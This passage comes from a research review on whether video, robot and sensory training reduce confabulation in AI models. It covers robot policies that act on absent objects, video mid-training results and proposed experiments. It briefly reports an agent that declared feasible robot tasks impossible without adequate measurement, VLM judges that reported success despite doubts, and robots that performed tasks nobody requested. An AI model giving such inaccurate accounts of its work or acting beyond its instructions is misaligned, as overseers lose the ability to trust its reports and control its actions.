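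Predicting video could also teach a model to work out what a partial view shows, which rebuilding images doesn't teach. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 16% of the failures involved objects that were partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. A model trained on video of people walking behind parked cars and coming out again might get better at these cases, but it might also become more confident about things it can't see.

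A fairly simple experiment could separate these possibilities by training three copies of a VLM on the same captioned video. One would learn only to predict the text, one would also reconstruct the current frame, and one would also predict the features of a frame one second later. If the third copy invented fewer objects than the second without missing more real ones or refusing more questions, the improvement would have to come from prediction and not just from retaining visual detail.

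## Do robot models notice when an instruction does not fit the scene?

Robot models mostly don't notice when an instruction doesn't fit the scene. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts out as a vision-language model (VLM), so it may well recognize what the camera shows, but when someone asks it for an object that isn't there, it usually moves anyway. Such an instruction assumes something false about the scene, so this behavior is relevant to claim (b), which is about scenes a model can see. Some robot models now learn to predict video as well as movements, but so far they haven't done clearly better.

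### How a VLM becomes a robot model

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes a VLA as a policy that predicts the next chunk of movements $a_t$ from recent observations $o_{\le t}$ and the instruction $\ell$, which we can write as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)$$

Developers commonly get movements out of a VLM in one of two ways. They can turn movements into tokens, which the VLM predicts as it predicts words. Or they can attach an action expert, a network that uses the VLM's internal features to turn noise into smooth movements. The action expert often learns by flow matching, as many video generators do, but with a recorded movement in place of the clean video clip. Two widely tested VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, have an action expert.

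The training data are demonstrations, typically recorded while a person steers the robot through a task. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that these data include no examples in which the right response is to do nothing. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has finished the task, and some developers also delete the steps in which the robot stands still. A text model can write "I don't know", even if its training discourages it, but an ordinary VLA has learned no equivalent response.

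### When is a movement made up?

Closing a gripper on an empty spot only makes sense if something is there. Anyone watching a robot arm do this while reaching for a missing bottle would take it for a mistake about the scene, even though a movement isn't a statement that the bottle is there.

A robot can also attempt an impossible instruction, or do something else instead without warning. It can repeat a behavior from training regardless of the instruction. If the system produces text, it can report a success that never happened, which is confabulation in the full sense.

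### Reaching for a bottle that isn't there

Many of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which leading models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this figure means little, because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to see.

Larger changes were tested on a task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When alphabet soup replaced the bottle, the arm picked up the soup. When the bottle was removed, the gripper closed on the place where it usually stood. When the instruction was changed to "xxx", the arm still fetched the salad dressing. These are single examples, but the measured results also suggest that the models memorized positions. Once an object had moved more than 0.2 units from its usual place, the success rates of π0 and an older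 model, OpenVLA, dropped to zero. π0.5 coped with shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, measured how often robot models repeat a learned action instead of following the instruction. They left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, which was visible, within reach and familiar from training. In 86.5% of simulated trials, π0.5 still went for the object it had learned to pick up in that scene, and GR00T N1.7 did so in 96.5%. On real robots, the figures were 80.8% and 94.2%.

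The models did encode the new instruction, since a simple classifier could identify the requested object from their internal activity with high accuracy, but that information rarely determined what the arm did. Similarly, a VLM can encode a bus in a picture and still answer that the picture contains a motorcycle. The VLM's wrong answer often comes from text statistics that override the image, whereas the robot's habit seems to come from the image. When *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. The models depend heavily on camera input, but they seem to use it to recognize a familiar situation rather than to check the instruction against the scene.

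### Why the words stop mattering

Suppose that in the training data, each scene $v$ comes with only one instruction. The instruction then adds nothing that the scene doesn't already reveal, and

$$p(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v)$$

A model can predict the recorded movements just as well without using the instructions, so training does not push it to use them. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a VLA with the instructions hidden. Across 24 simulated tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. Fei and colleagues found that deleting the instruction hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT's performance on one group of LIBERO tasks, but its success rate dropped to nearly zero when they asked for a different object.

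Robot models depend on the instruction much more when one scene allows several tasks. In LIBERO-Object, a model can tell from the scene which object to pick up. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks take place in the same kitchen. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instructions with random sentences, π0.5's success at the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in LIBERO-Object, but from 98.0% to 11.7% in LIBERO-Goal. In the same kitchen, Jang and colleagues gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 the instruction for a different task from the one the scene was set up for. The models carried out the instructed task 92% and 96% of the time.

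So VLAs can learn to follow instructions if their training data make the instructions necessary for choosing the right action. Similarly, world models predict failed grasps better after training on the same scene with different movements and outcomes. More recordings of one familiar routine wouldn't help either kind of model much.

### Impossible instructions

A model can follow valid instructions without being able to notice invalid ones. Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T models invalid instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", in 200 starting arrangements of the kitchen. Neither model held still in any run, and they completed some other task, such as moving a bowl, in 61% and 73% of runs.

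Jang and colleagues also tested six models with an empty instruction. Each model moved the robot in all 200 of its runs, and five of the models completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but the stove was the first thing its gripper touched in 198 runs. A model with a low completion rate can therefore still make many unwanted movements.

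For *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) wrote 1,413 instructions that contradicted themselves, named absent objects, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. They compared each run with one in which the same model started from the same arrangement but received the valid instruction.

Across eight models, the robot completed the original task in 64% of runs when the new instruction named an absent object, compared with about 90% when the instruction was valid. When the instruction was physically impossible, it did so in 47% of runs, compared with 92% for valid instructions. Some of these completions are defensible, since someone who asks for the blue bowl when the only bowl is white may want the white one. A person would probably mention the difference, but these models had no way to do so.

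When the robots didn't complete the original task after an invalid instruction, they had usually set off towards the original object and gone wrong later, rather than refused. Hou and colleagues took cases where a model had succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the invalid one, and measured how much closer the gripper got to that object in each run than it had been at the start. If it got 30 centimetres closer with the valid instruction and 21 with the invalid one, the ratio would be 70%. The models' average ratios were between 59% and 74%. Hou and colleagues call this pattern "Failed Persistence", though they note that it doesn't describe every failure.

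### Can a robot learn to object?

Warning robot models about missing or invalid instructions doesn't work. Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, and none of the six models held still in any run without a real task. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success on valid instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. Hou and colleagues had similar trouble when they told models to check the instruction first. π0-FAST then completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the instruction was invalid, but 38.8 points less often when it was valid. The models had learned from sentences that each described a task, so they probably treated the warning as part of a task description.

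A check outside the model did better. Jang and colleagues had each model plan its first movements twice, once with the instruction and once without. If the two plans differed by no more than the model's usual random variation, the arm stayed still. For five of the six models, this stopped the robot in at least 96% of runs when the instruction was empty or meaningless, and blocked no more than 5% of valid instructions. For π0.5, it blocked 22% of valid instructions. The check can only detect instructions that don't affect the planned movements, so it would probably miss an impossible instruction that does.

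Retraining can also help, but what the model learns depends on the examples. Jang and colleagues retrained GR00T N1.7 after replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, vague or random text, for which the correct response was to hold still. In 1,800 runs with such text, the retrained models never completed a task, although the arm still drifted by several centimetres in many runs. But when the instruction named an absent object, they completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs, about as often as a model without this training. They had learned to recognize text that doesn't look like an instruction, but had not learned to compare an instruction with the scene.

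*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) extended a VLA called LLARVA by adding false instructions about absent objects to its simulated training demonstrations. Some named a plausible object from another task, such as a safe when the scene contained a jar, and the model learned to reply "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?" Others were absurd, such as a request to open an elephant, and the model learned to say that it couldn't find one and then stop.

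The tests covered nine tasks, with 25 episodes of each. The new model detected every plausible false instruction and, depending on the task, 80% to 100% of the absurd ones. The original LLARVA detected none, as expected, since it had trained only on valid instructions. With valid instructions, the new model succeeded 42.7% of the time and the original 38.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Detecting false instructions also proved separate from physical skill, since the new model detected all of them in the jar task but never closed the jar.

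This is the clearest evidence that a robot model can learn to object to a false instruction, but training and testing used the same few simulated tasks and the same method of creating false instructions, which made the test easier. A model could do well by learning that "jar" belongs with one scene and "drawer" with another, without checking whether the object is in the image. Hsieh and colleagues haven't tested the model on real robots.

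A robot can also reject instructions too readily. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies robots that search a building for an object, where one view isn't enough to establish that the object is missing. Simply giving a model a "not found" option could make it give up before it had searched properly. Tests with false instructions therefore need to include valid ones too.

### Reports of what happened

Developers often use a vision-language model to judge whether a robot has finished its task. *FailBench* (2026) informally examined a small share of such judges' errors by hand. The judges usually detected when a robot had picked up the wrong object, but they often missed a grasp that slipped or a gripper that closed on nothing. They frequently mentioned the detail they were unsure about and then reported success. This pattern resembles the success bias of robot world models.

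Language agents that direct robots can also make the opposite mistake and report that a feasible task is impossible. In *Skeptic* (2026), an agent coordinates the search for new robot skills. An audit listed tasks that the agent had declared impossible without a final measurement, although the robot succeeded at each of them at least 90% of the time in another round of experiments. The agent had based some of these conclusions on measurements of the wrong object and had carried others over from a related task. These are also confabulations, because the agent had no adequate basis for what it reported.

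Some false reports occur because the model accepts a false assumption in the question. *Beyond Description* (2025) asked models about videos of actions, and some of the questions contained false assumptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 517 answers that scored zero, but only 151 when the prompt warned that a question might contain a false premise. The warning removed about 70% of the failures without improving the model's vision. Warnings seem to work much better on a model that answers in text than on a VLA, perhaps because the VLA has lost some of its language ability.

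### What robot training does to question answering

Training a VLM on robot movements can destroy its ability to answer questions. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, an object-recognition test, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable yes-or-no answers, and the score doesn't show that it could no longer recognize objects. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary visual question answering data didn't prevent the decline.

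One cause is the action expert. It starts with random weights, so early in training its errors send large and unhelpful corrections back into the VLM. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) blocks those corrections. In simplified form, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}\big(\phi;\ \mathrm{sg}(h_\theta)\big)$$

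Here $\theta$ stands for the VLM's weights, $\phi$ for the action expert's weights and $h_\theta$ for the features that the VLM passes to the action expert. As in V-JEPA 2, "sg" blocks the training signal, in this case from the action expert back to the VLM. The VLM still learns about movements, but only by predicting them as tokens. Without that prediction, nothing would teach the VLM to provide the features that the action expert needs.

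According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.6 trains this way and keeps its ability to follow language. π0.5 also keeps more of that ability than π0 did, even without the block. *Actions as Language* (2025) instead describes the movements in words, so that the robot data look more like the text the VLM was trained on. Training then needs to adjust only a small set of added weights. In more than 800 experiments with real robots, the resulting model could follow instructions in several languages and handle some tasks it hadn't trained on.

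These remedies preserve knowledge but don't ensure that a robot uses it. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 followed a changed request more often than the other models, but still in only 13% of trials. A model could keep a perfect POPE score and correctly answer that there is no bottle on the table, but still reach for one.

### Models that predict video and movement together

The world-action model LingBot-VA alternates between generating future frames and generating actions. Fast-WAM, another world-action model, built from the video generator Wan 2.2, learns to predict video during training but skips that step when controlling a robot. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world models for manipulation that some systems get most of their benefit from this kind of training, not from predicting the future while they act.

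Robot models that learned to predict video should do better on the tests above if that training made them check the instruction against the scene. The table combines results from Jiang and colleagues, who asked for a different object, and Jang and colleagues, who gave an empty instruction.

| Model | Learns to predict video | Went for the usual object when asked for another | Completed a task without an instruction |
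|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No | 86.5% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | No | 96.5% | 43.5% |
| LingBot-VA | Yes | 96.3% | – |
| Fast-WAM | Yes | 98.3% | 30.5% |

Fast-WAM completed fewer unrequested tasks than π0.5 or GR00T, but it moved and touched something in every run, so this was not because it refrained from acting. It was also the most likely of the four models to reach for the usual object.

Predicting features instead of video gave similar results. VLA-JEPA, a robot model with a latent world model, completed the original task in 69.1% of Hou and colleagues' runs with invalid instructions. The eight models ranged from 22.5% to 77.2%. OpenVLA had the lowest rate and was also the worst at valid tasks. When VLA-JEPA failed to complete the original task, it reduced its movements by 32%, more than any other model except OpenVLA, but its gripper still covered 67% of the usual approach, about average.

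Video prediction alone wouldn't help, because a model can learn to predict the video very well without using the instruction. If every recording of a scene shows the robot picking up the salad dressing, the next frames are as predictable from the scene as the movements are. Video prediction would teach the model to use the instruction only if the same scene led to different videos under different instructions.

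World-action models do cope well with other changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes one that succeeded on 87.8% of the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, and on 91.2% of those with reworded instructions. This is clearly better than WorldVLA, an earlier model also trained on world modelling. Its success fell from 79.1% to 44.2% when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions. But a reworded instruction is still valid, so a robot passes this test by carrying on with the task. None of these experiments required a world-action model to refuse in words or to report whether it succeeded.

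### Why the comparison is still missing

For *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks from 2017 to 2026, looking for tests that could settle whether prediction helps robots at all. Only 11 explicitly compare a world model with a model that goes straight from observation to action. Another 11 do so partially, and the other 138 accept any kind of model without comparing particular kinds. Several of the 11 explicit comparisons don't involve controlling a robot. ComPhy, for example, tests whether a model can infer hidden masses and charges from collisions.

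Only four benchmarks turn a world model's predictions into movements and score the result, and none of those four compares the two kinds of model skill by skill. Jena and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can yet say whether world models make better robots. They propose running both kinds on the same tasks and reporting the difference for each skill $k$:

$$\delta_k = \text{success}_k(\text{with prediction}) - \text{success}_k(\text{without prediction})$$

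They expect prediction to matter most where objects are hidden, tasks are long, or the robot has to consider what would happen if it acted differently. Benchmarks almost never measure the last of these.

Jiang, Jang and Hou and their colleagues ran both kinds of model under the same conditions, which most benchmarks don't do. But Fast-WAM and π0.5 differ in their original training, size and design as well as in whether they predict video, so they aren't the matched pair that $\delta_k$ requires. Even a matched comparison would miss the failures in this section if it counted only completed tasks. A robot told to fetch a missing bottle can't succeed, so the test would have to give credit for stopping and for saying why.

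## Does video training make written answers more factual?

There is no good evidence yet that video training makes written answers more factual. In the most direct experiment, a small language model that learned to predict raw video got better at questions about images and videos, but its scores on text questions hardly changed. The researchers measured accuracy, not how often the model made things up. Claim (c), about statements on subjects like history, medicine or law, is therefore still largely untested.

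### Training a language model on raw video

Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, started with Qwen3-1.7B, a text model with 1.7 billion parameters. They added a training stage that used 6.99 million clips from YouTube, without captions. Each clip had 16 frames, taken five seconds apart. A vision encoder turned every frame into a grid of feature vectors, or visual tokens, and the model learned to predict each token $v_{i+1}$ from the tokens before it. For a clip of $L$ tokens, the loss is

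$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\left(1 - \frac{\hat v_{i+1}\cdot v_{i+1}}{\lVert \hat v_{i+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_{i+1}\rVert}\right)$$

which is zero when every prediction $\hat v_{i+1}$ points in the same direction as the real token. Like V-JEPA 2, the model predicts features instead of pixels.

The researchers then gave the same instruction tuning on images with text to this model and to a copy that had skipped the video stage. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

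| Test | Original Qwen3-1.7B | Tuned, without video | Tuned, with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 4 video benchmarks | – | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Average of 10 image benchmarks | – | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Average of 14 text benchmarks | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 71.5 | 72.3 | 72.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
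| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |

The video stage improved every image and video score, which gives some support to claim (b), about visible scenes. But the other copy got no extra training in place of the video, so part of the gain may come from more training on images of any kind.

The text average rose by 0.9 points, about 96% of it from three tests of mathematics and reasoning (GSM8K, BBH and MATH500). Instruction tuning on images had badly hurt the model's scores on all three, and the copy with video training lost less. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the video stage had already adapted the model to visual tokens, so instruction tuning had to change it less. If so, video training preserved abilities the model already had rather than teaching it new facts. Even this protective effect is uncertain, because the video model's lead on BBH was 5.5 points, while instruction-tuning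 runs from the same starting point differed by 11.7.

On the nine tests of knowledge and common sense, the average gain was 0.3 points, and no score changed by more than 1.4. The PIQA result fits least well with LeCun's argument that text leaves out what everyone knows, because video should help most on that test. But a cup falls from a table in less than half a second, so a model that receives one frame every five seconds will rarely get a frame of the fall. A test with more frames per second would be fairer.

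None of the 28 benchmarks measures fabrication, abstention or calibration. For most of the text tests, the researchers took the listed option that the model rated most probable as its answer. The model didn't write anything in these tests, so it couldn't invent a court ruling or say "I don't know."

### Did the order of the frames matter?

Hwang and colleagues also trained versions of the model to predict captions instead of visual tokens:

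| Training target | Video | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra stage | 49.7 | 48.7 | 48.0 |
| Caption of the current frame | 51.3 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| Caption of the next frame | 52.5 | 53.5 | 47.4 |
| Next visual token | 52.6 | 53.8 | 48.9 |

Predicting a caption of the next frame improved the image average by almost five points, while predicting a caption of the current frame barely changed it. This suggests that looking ahead may help, even when the prediction is in words, but the table has only one result for each target, and results vary between training runs.

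The visual-token result is weaker evidence about the effect of predicting future events. The totals imply about 576 visual tokens per frame, so nearly every prediction is about the next patch of a frame the model has already partly received. A model could do well mostly by learning how still images tend to continue from one patch to the next. Hwang and colleagues say experiments with shuffled frames are needed to find out whether the gains come from the order of events or just from more visual data.

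### Mixing video in from the start

Qwen3-1.7B had already learned from a very large amount of text before it received any video. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch in *Beyond Language Modeling*. One model learned from 520 billion tokens of text. Others learned from the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images, or a mixture that also included video with actions. LeCun is one of the paper's senior authors.

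They measured text quality by perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The model with added video did slightly better than the text-only model on web text like that in its training data. On a collection of notes that differed more from the training data, all the mixed models did slightly worse than the text-only model. Captioned images harmed text prediction more than video did, probably because captions are worded differently from ordinary text.

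So video seems to neither help nor harm a language model much. In a separate set of runs, text clearly improved image generation, while images had almost no effect on text. The models' separate feed-forward layers for text and images may partly explain this. They reduce interference, but may also limit how much the text side can learn from video.

A better perplexity wouldn't necessarily mean more truthful answers, either, since predicting popular misconceptions in the text also improves it.

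In *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the factual accuracy of a text-only model with that of a same-sized model also trained on images, audio and video. They matched the text data and training schedule. The text-only and multimodal models scored 81.2% and 81.7% respectively on MMLU, 61.8% and 61.6% on the harder MMLU-Pro, and 38.2% and 40.1% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. They concluded that adding visual or audio signals brought no measurable gain in language ability.

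### Do models that take in images know more?

Ordinary vision-language models (VLMs) take images as input but don't learn to predict them, so they provide only indirect evidence about sensory prediction. Still, if training on images made a model's knowledge more reliable, VLMs should answer factual questions more accurately than text-only models.

Video training mostly doesn't make written answers more factual. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares a vision-language model (VLM) with 235 billion parameters to a text-only model of the same size. The VLM scored lower on MMLU-Pro (81.8% against 83.0%) and the science test GPQA (74.3% against 77.5%), but higher on a mathematics competition (74.7% against 70.3%). These finished products differ in more than their use of images, so the small gaps don't show that images did harm.

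*Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained several language models on 80,000 examples of conversation and reasoning about images. It then tested them without images on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test made up of questions that many people answer with a misconception. On one multiple-choice version of the test, a raw LLaMA 2 model improved from 38.9% to 46.0% when the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights. But Vicuna, which had already learned to follow instructions, fell from 47.0% to 35.8% when they retrained all its weights.

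As a control, Tu and colleagues removed the images and trained LLaMA 2 models on only the text of the same examples. The models still got most of the benefit, so most of it came from the well-written text. Including the images added 2.5 points on average across three models and three tests.

Training on images may instead help a model use knowledge it already has. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven vision-language models with the language models they were built from. The researchers described scenes in words and asked yes-or-no questions that required knowing, for example, that a dog is a mammal. Six of the seven vision-language models did better than their text-only versions. But when asked directly whether a cat is an animal, most pairs did about equally well, and the added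 training had hardly changed how the models organized such categories internally.

VLMs can also get worse at recalling facts when a question comes with a picture. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 VLMs factual questions about things in photographs, such as which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. They kept only questions where the VLM had correctly identified the subject, and asked each VLM's underlying language model the same questions in text, with the subject named. Eleven of the 14 did worse with the picture. LLaVA-1.5-13B got 28% right, compared with 44% for its language model. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which got 73% with the picture and 77% without it.

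The largest gaps seem to arise because the models recognize the subject of a picture too late. A language model retrieves many facts in its early layers, as soon as it has processed a name, but the LLaVA models recognized the subject only in middle or late layers. When Venhoff and colleagues copied the language model's early-layer outputs into the VLM, they recovered about 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. Step-by-step reasoning also helped, probably because the model could first write down the name. It raised Pixtral-Large's accuracy from 56% to 71%, close to its language model's 72%.

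### Simulated experience in words

Sutton's argument is about acting and seeing the result, which passive video doesn't provide. *Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gave language models something closer to that experience. The researchers ran agents in a simulated household called VirtualHome, where they either pursued goals such as setting a table or wandered around moving objects at random. The researchers then turned records of this activity into text exercises, such as writing a plan or working out which objects were now in a room.

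To keep the models from forgetting what they knew, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{household}}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the original value of a weight and $F_i$ estimates how important that weight was for predicting ordinary text, so changing an important weight adds a larger penalty.

Scores on 18 household and tracking tasks rose by 64% on average relative to the original models. In one case, accuracy at counting objects rose from 30% to 67%. Perplexity on general text got slightly worse, from 3.44 to 3.54. The models learned a lot about where objects end up when people move them, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test whether they made fewer false statements about anything else. The models also learned from the simulator's correct answers in words and never received an image.

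*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) reports that models scored up to 7 points higher on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad after practising on questions generated with a simulator. Like the earlier result, this is a gain in accuracy on the subject the simulator covers.

Learning to act can also weaken some of a model's other abilities. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) fine-tuned a Gemini model to play video games from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse. According to the paper, the agent's scores were lower than the original model's by 19.5% on GPQA, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 8.4% on coding, in relative terms, so a GPQA score of 60 would fall to about 48. Although the agent learned to choose actions rather than to predict what it would see next, the result shows that experience in a simulated world doesn't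 automatically make a model better at science questions.

### What text-only models miss about a flower

Psychologists can test more precisely what language leaves out by comparing how people and models rate words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 4,400 words. Some questions were about qualities such as how exciting a flower is, and others were about how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

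The researchers checked, for each question and each of four models, whether the model's ratings matched a person's as well as another person's would. They found no sign that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons for general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 also improved on the text-only GPT-3.5 mainly in qualities related to vision.

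That fits the idea that images fill a gap, but GPT-4 was also much larger than GPT-3.5. Gemini had trained on images too, yet it did not match human ratings well on the senses or movement. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, found that GPT-4o, which also handles audio and video, matched human ratings of the senses no better than GPT-4 did.

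Text can close much of the gap as well. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings, without any new images or sounds. The correlation between how the model and people arranged concepts rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on similar information in question-and-answer form helped much less, so the model may have learned mainly how to fill in ratings. In a task without ratings, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 language models differed greatly from people in the properties they listed for abstract concepts.

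Either way, these studies measure how closely a model's concepts resemble a person's, not how accurate its answers are. A person can know that roses have a scent without ever having smelled one, and smelling thousands of them doesn't teach anyone where roses were first grown. A more human concept of a flower might prevent some mistakes about flowers, but it gives no reason to expect that a model will invent fewer court rulings.

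### The missing experiment

A decisive test of claim (c) would start with identical copies of one language model and give each a different extra stage of training, with equal computing power. All copies would then go through the same instruction tuning. With five versions, each adds one thing to the version above it:

| Extra training | What it adds |
|---|---|
| More text | Extra training of any kind |
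| Captions of video clips | Descriptions of the scenes in the clips |
| The clips, with their frames shuffled | The images themselves |
| The clips in the right order | How scenes change over time |
| The clips in order, with actions | What someone did to cause the changes |

If ordered video did no better than shuffled frames, for example, any benefit would come from more images, not from learning to predict events. The three video versions would need the same footage, which rules out most YouTube videos because they have no record of actions. Footage from robots or video games would work, though it covers fewer subjects. Every version should also get the same amount of ordinary text during the extra stage, so that none forgets more than the others.

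Researchers would need to remove speech and writing from the clips, because a model that reads a date on a lecture slide has learned a fact from text, even if the text appeared in a video. Among image benchmarks, Hwang and colleagues' model improved most on charts (8.2 points), which suggests that it may have become better at reading.

The models should answer in their own words, without a picture, and be allowed to say "I don't know". The questions should cover everyday physical events such as a cup spilling, common misconceptions, arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and some things nobody could know. If the theory is right, training on video should improve answers about physical events without affecting answers about arbitrary facts.

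Counting wrong answers alone would be misleading. Suppose that out of every 100 questions, the models answer as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text | 50 | 30 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Ordered video | 45 | 27 | 28 | 37.5% |

The video model makes fewer false statements because it answers fewer questions, but the same share of its answers are wrong. To separate knowledge from caution, researchers could also have each model state its confidence and compare the models' accuracy on, say, the 70% of questions about which each is most confident.

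The stated confidence would also show whether calibration had improved. A common measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ the total. If a model says it is 90% sure of 200 answers and gets 140 of them right, that group has a gap of 20 points.

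### How many questions and how many training runs?

Suppose that the true error rates are 30% with extra text and 27% with ordered video. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions per model has to be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.30\times0.70 + 0.27\times0.73\right]}{(0.30-0.27)^2} \approx 3{,}550$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If researchers planned four comparisons, each between neighbouring versions in the list, and divided the 5% equally among them, the number would rise to about 5,040.

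This formula assumes that each model gets its own random sample of questions. Fewer questions are needed if all models get the same ones, because then no model gets a harder set by chance. If the text model alone is wrong on 9% of the questions and the video model alone is wrong on 6%, about 1,300 shared questions are enough for a single comparison.

More questions would measure the two models more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether video or an unlucky training run caused the difference. Two runs with the same data can produce different models because the order of the examples and some starting weights are random. If the error rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one run of each version would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 2 \approx 2.8$ points from chance alone, nearly as large as the 3-point effect.

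The number of runs needed for each version, with the same significance level and chance of detection, is roughly

$$R = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 2^2}{3^2} \approx 7$$

or slightly more, because researchers would have to estimate the variation from the runs themselves. Each run would have to repeat both the extra stage and the instruction tuning, since the 11.7-point gap on BBH arose in the tuning alone. Five versions with seven runs each make 35 runs, and Hwang and colleagues used 128 high-end processors for one. Shorter runs might be enough, because their image and video gains appeared within the first 30% of the video stage, but nobody knows whether a gain in factual reliability would appear as early.

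## What kind of grounding would make a model more truthful?

A model would probably make fewer false statements if it could check its answers against evidence and were penalized for guessing. People who say AI needs "grounding" often mean something else, such as a link between words and things, or training on sensory data. The word can refer to at least five links, which affect the three failures (input-faithfulness errors, factual errors and failure to abstain) differently.

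| Link | Failures it could reduce | How |
|---|---|---|
| Words to the things they refer to | None directly | It makes a statement true or false of something, but doesn't favour true statements |
| Expectations to sensory data | Input-faithfulness errors, and factual errors about everyday physical events | The model's guesses about what it can't see clearly become more accurate |
| An answer to evidence at hand | Input-faithfulness errors and factual errors | The model can compare the answer with a document, an image or a tool's result |
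| A wrong answer to a cost | Failure to abstain | Silence becomes the better choice when the model is unsure |
| A confidence report to the model's real chance of being right | Failure to abstain | The model, its user or a planner can tell which answers not to rely on |

### Words and things

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. The problem is like trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word is defined only by other words. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, such as what an object looks like.

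The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in two castaways' messages. It then cuts the cable and replies to one castaway in place of the other. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus couldn't connect the word "coconut" to actual coconuts, and would fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often give plausible answers to such questions.

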